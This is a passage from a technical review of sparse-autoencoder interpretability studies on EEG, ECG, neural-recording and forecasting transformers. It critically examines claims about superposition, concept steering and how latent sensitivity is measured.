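They fine-tuned all three encoders to classify recordings as normal or abnormal. The encoders' AUROC ranged from 0.939 to 0.954. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal recording gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

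For every layer they trained TopK autoencoders of seven sizes. A dictionary with expansion E had E times as many latents as the layer's dimensions, and 8E of them were active for each vector. With E = 64, a SleepFM vector of only 128 numbers had 512 active latents. Even with E = 8, 64 of SleepFM's 1,024 latents were active. Ignoring constant factors, the compressed-sensing formula from earlier then gives a requirement of about 177 dimensions, more than the 128 available. Replacing any one layer with its reconstruction lowered the average AUROC by no more than 0.017, but with so many active latents, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents match the model's own features.

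Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues sorted latents using five labels: abnormality, age group, sex, psychiatric medication and antiseizure medication. They called a latent separable if it was associated with one label, entangled if it was associated with several, and dead if it was inactive or uninformative about the labels.

A latent can be entangled in this sense without mixing several features. In the earlier example with age and illness, a latent that perfectly detected only illness would be active for 80% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones, so the test would associate it with both age and illness. The same problem arises with epilepsy and medication, because people with epilepsy often take antiseizure drugs.

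For each layer, the researchers chose the dictionary with the highest score, calculated as the share of separable latents minus the share of dead ones. An expansion of 8 scored highest in 15 of REVE's 22 layers, 3 of LaBraM's 12 and 2 of SleepFM's 3. Much smaller dictionaries, with expansions of 1 or 2, scored highest in LaBraM's first three and last three layers and in REVE's layers 2 and 22.

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues attribute the small dictionaries to compression for the classification task. This is plausible for the last layers, but less so for the first ones, which fine-tuning seems to change least. The selection rule can't test whether early layers need the largest dictionaries, as one might expect if they were the most crowded. An early layer might hold thousands of waveform features unrelated to the five labels. A large dictionary that captured them all would have many "dead"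 latents, so the rule would select a smaller one.

### Steering one concept without another

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues also tested whether they could remove one concept from a layer without damaging another:

1. Fit a linear classifier for the target concept and rank the latents by how closely their directions align with the classifier's direction.
2. Set a fraction f of the latents, starting from the top of the ranking, to their average values in a target group, such as people with normal recordings.
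3. Reconstruct the activation vector and apply two fixed probes, one for the target concept and one for another concept.
4. Repeat for values of f from 0 to 1.

If A(f) is a probe's AUROC, the selectivity is the area between the two curves:

Δ = ∫₀¹ [A_other(f) − A_target(f)] df.

The final score, excess selectivity, subtracts the average Δ for latents in random order. This corrects for cases where one concept is easier to read from the start or deteriorates faster under any edit.

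For example, suppose both probes start at 0.9. The target's AUROC falls linearly to 0.5 by f = 0.2 and stays there, while the other's falls linearly to 0.5 over the whole range. The areas under the curves are 0.54 and 0.70, so Δ is 0.16. If a random order makes both probes fall together, the excess selectivity is also 0.16. If the ranked edit instead makes both fall to 0.5 by f = 0.2, the score is zero, because the edit has removed the target concept but damaged the other just as much. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call this a "wrecking-ball" intervention.

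They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Examples |
|---|---|
| Readable and steerable | Abnormality and age in SleepFM's layers 2 and 3; antiseizure medication in LaBraM's layer 12 |
| Readable but not selectively steerable | Abnormality in the REVE layers chosen as examples; age in LaBraM's layer 4; psychiatric medication in SleepFM's layer 1 |
| Hard to read (AUROC below 0.7) | Sex in all three encoders |

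How entangled age and abnormality are depends on the model and the layer. In LaBraM's layer 4, removing age also removed abnormality, which fits the paper's abstract, where the two are described as impossible to suppress separately. That description doesn't fit SleepFM's later layers, where each could be steered with little damage to the other.

Some entanglement between age and abnormality may be appropriate. Slow waves are normal in young children but can be a sign of disease in awake adults, and the dataset included both groups. A model has to take age into account to detect abnormality correctly, so removing information about age should make it less accurate.

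In SleepFM and LaBraM, the failures in the table come from earlier layers than the successes. But the failures and successes involve different concepts, so they don't show that any one concept became easier to steer with depth. In REVE, the deepest of the three models, abnormality was readable but not steerable at any of the example layers.

The researchers trained a small network to estimate a frequency spectrum from an activation vector, so that they could see what steering did to the signal. They then steered SleepFM's second-layer activations for an abnormal adult recording towards normal. Slow-wave power fell and the alpha peak returned, and after 164 of the 1,024 latents had changed, the whole spectrum lay in the normal range. A neurologist would hope to see these changes. But setting enough latents to their normal averages would produce a normal spectrum whatever the latents represented,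 so it would help to know what effect changing 164 other latents has.

### Heart diagnoses across six layers

In an ECG model, readability rose with depth for many concepts at once. Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *CADENCE*, studied CSFM, which has six layers of 768 dimensions each. They kept the model frozen, so fine-tuning on the labels can't explain the rise. For each layer they averaged the vectors over all patches and fitted linear probes for 16 diagnoses. These are the AUROCs for six of them:

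| Diagnosis | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation (irregular rhythm) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Prolonged PR interval (slow conduction to the ventricles) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Inferior infarct (heart attack damage) | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
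| Anterior infarct | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

All 16 diagnoses were easier to read at layer 6 than at layer 1. The average score rose from 0.81 at layer 1 to 0.92 at layer 4 and 0.93 at layer 6. Age and abnormal waveform shapes also became easier to read with depth.

Much of this could come from attention combining information from different patches, which would not require superposition. To recognise atrial fibrillation, the model has to compare the gaps between several beats, and a prolonged PR interval lasts longer than two patches. Left bundle branch block, which changes the shape of every beat, was already easy to read at layer 1.

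### Whether the heart dictionary undid superposition

Duan and colleagues also trained a dictionary of 8,192 latents for each layer, with an average of 128 active per patch. Probes on the latents scored higher than probes on the original vectors, and the difference was larger at layer 1 (0.843 versus 0.805 for the diagnoses) than at layer 6 (0.946 versus 0.929). They see this as consistent with the dictionaries separating features that early layers still hold in superposition.

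However, the two kinds of probe also received different summaries of the recording. Duan and colleagues used the average over patches for the original vectors and the maximum for the latents. Suppose a single abnormal beat activates a latent at strength 1 in 12 of the 1,200 patches. Its maximum is 1 but its average is only 0.01, which a little unrelated activity could hide. The latents also gave the probe more than ten times as many inputs, and the autoencoder adds a nonlinear step. Any of these differences could explain the advantage at layer 1.

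A comparison of single units suggests the opposite. At layer 6, the best latent for each diagnosis scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.78 for the best coordinate of the original vector. Duan and colleagues write that latents scored higher for the diagnoses at every layer, but the scores they list for layer 1 average 0.73 for latents and 0.74 for coordinates. At that layer, the best coordinate did better for 8 of the 16 diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation. If early layers already represented these diagnoses in superposition and the dictionary separated them, single latents should have had a clear advantage there. It seems more likely that most of the diagnoses did not yet have their own directions.

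The later latents seem to respond to meaningful parts of the signal. One is active on premature ventricular beats and inactive on the normal beats around them. The dictionaries also transferred without retraining to a separate collection of ECGs, where the best latents averaged 0.825 across the diagnostic groups, compared with 0.720 for the best coordinates.

Duan and colleagues also removed individual latents and measured the effect on linear predictors for four targets, including left bundle branch block and age. For each target, they chose the latent that contributed most to the prediction. Removing it lowered that prediction, while removing other latents left it unchanged. Because the predictor and the decoder are both linear, removing the chosen latent had to lower the prediction by exactly its contribution. They also made the edit after the last layer, so it doesn't show how the model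 uses the latent.

### Recordings from mouse neurons

An earlier study, *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025), applied a dictionary to POYO+, a transformer trained on calcium recordings, in which active neurons light up under a microscope. The recordings came from the visual cortex of mice watching moving stripes and other images. The dictionary had 192 latents for the 64 dimensions of the last cross-attention layer.

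The latents were more selective than the original dimensions. A typical latent responded strongly to 40% of the combinations of stripe direction and speed, compared with 90% for a typical original dimension. Passing the activations through the dictionary slightly lowered the model's accuracy for direction and speed, from about 45% to just above 40%.

Probes could also identify a recorded neuron's type, although POYO+ had never received cell-type labels. Freeman and colleagues removed the latents associated with SST cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. Accuracy for SST cells fell from 0.73 to 0.56, while accuracy for VIP cells, another type, did not change significantly. They attribute the remaining accuracy to latents that carried information about both types, so the dictionary had not fully separated them. Because the study covers only one layer, it can't show whether the cell types were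 more mixed earlier in the network.

### The size of an edit

Researchers often name a latent after a concept if removing that concept from the input changes its activity. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, show how this can mislead. They removed the alpha band from EEG recordings and, as a control, an equally wide band at 30 to 34 cycles per second. For each latent j, they recorded the share of tokens on which it was active, f_j, and calculated

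R = (average of |f_j without alpha − f_j originally|) / (average of |f_j without the control band − f_j originally|).

Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and depth, the average R was 7.33. But EEG is much stronger at alpha frequencies, so removing that band also changed the recordings 3.4 to 8.3 times as much. The average R is therefore not enough to conclude that the dictionaries had found alpha features.

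Cao and colleagues therefore matched the edits for size in each trial. If removing alpha changed a recording by 8 units and removing the control band changed it by 1, they applied only an eighth of the alpha edit. The average R fell to 1.42, and R was above 1 in 19 of the 27 combinations. Some sensitivity to alpha seems to remain, but one control band can't establish that the effect is specific to alpha. The result also depends on the measure of size. Dividing the original responses by the spectral energy removed, instead of by the change in the signal, gave an average of 0.28.

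The matched ratios were highest in the late layers of REVE on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement | 1.49 | 1.29 | 2.09 |
| Imagined speech | 1.86 | 1.48 | 3.74 |
| Mental arithmetic | 1.31 | 1.09 | 1.98 |

The ratios were lowest in the middle layers rather than rising steadily, and CBraMod did not show the same pattern. The test data came from only two people for imagined movement and four for mental arithmetic. R averages over the whole dictionary, so a high value doesn't mean that any single latent represents alpha waves.

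Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues' steering score partly addresses this problem because it compares how the same edit affects two concepts. But their random control matches only the number of latents changed, not how far the activation vector moves.

### A forecasting transformer without clear superposition

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026), which studied PatchTST, a transformer for forecasting, on eight datasets of other kinds of time series, including weather, electricity use and traffic. On several of these datasets, a single-layer version forecast about as well as the published three-layer version. Yıldırım trained autoencoders on the single-layer version's MLP neurons and replaced the original activations with the reconstructions. The autoencoders had half as many latents as neurons, the same number, or four times as many.

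The smallest and largest dictionaries differed in forecasting performance by only 0.214% on average. A dictionary with half as many latents as neurons can span at most half of the layer's dimensions, so most of the information the forecasts needed must have fit in that space. This is more direct evidence against a need for superposition than a dictionary's failure to find interpretable features would be. It also agrees with the theory, since features have little need to share dimensions when a task involves few of them.

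On the electricity data, even the largest dictionary raised the forecasting error by about 2 to 3%, so it missed some information useful for forecasting. The sparsity penalty left only one to three latents active for a typical electricity vector, and weaker features may have stayed in the residual. Yıldırım also writes that large parts of the wide dictionaries were inactive, but this was true mainly for traffic. In most of the other datasets, at least 93% of the latents were active at some point.

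Yıldırım suggests that medical signals may need richer representations than these forecasting tasks. Widening the heart model's dictionary from 4,096 to 32,768 latents also raised the explained variance only slightly, from 0.966 to 0.969. But the smallest dictionary already had more than five latents per dimension, so the comparison doesn't show whether 768 latents or fewer would have been enough.
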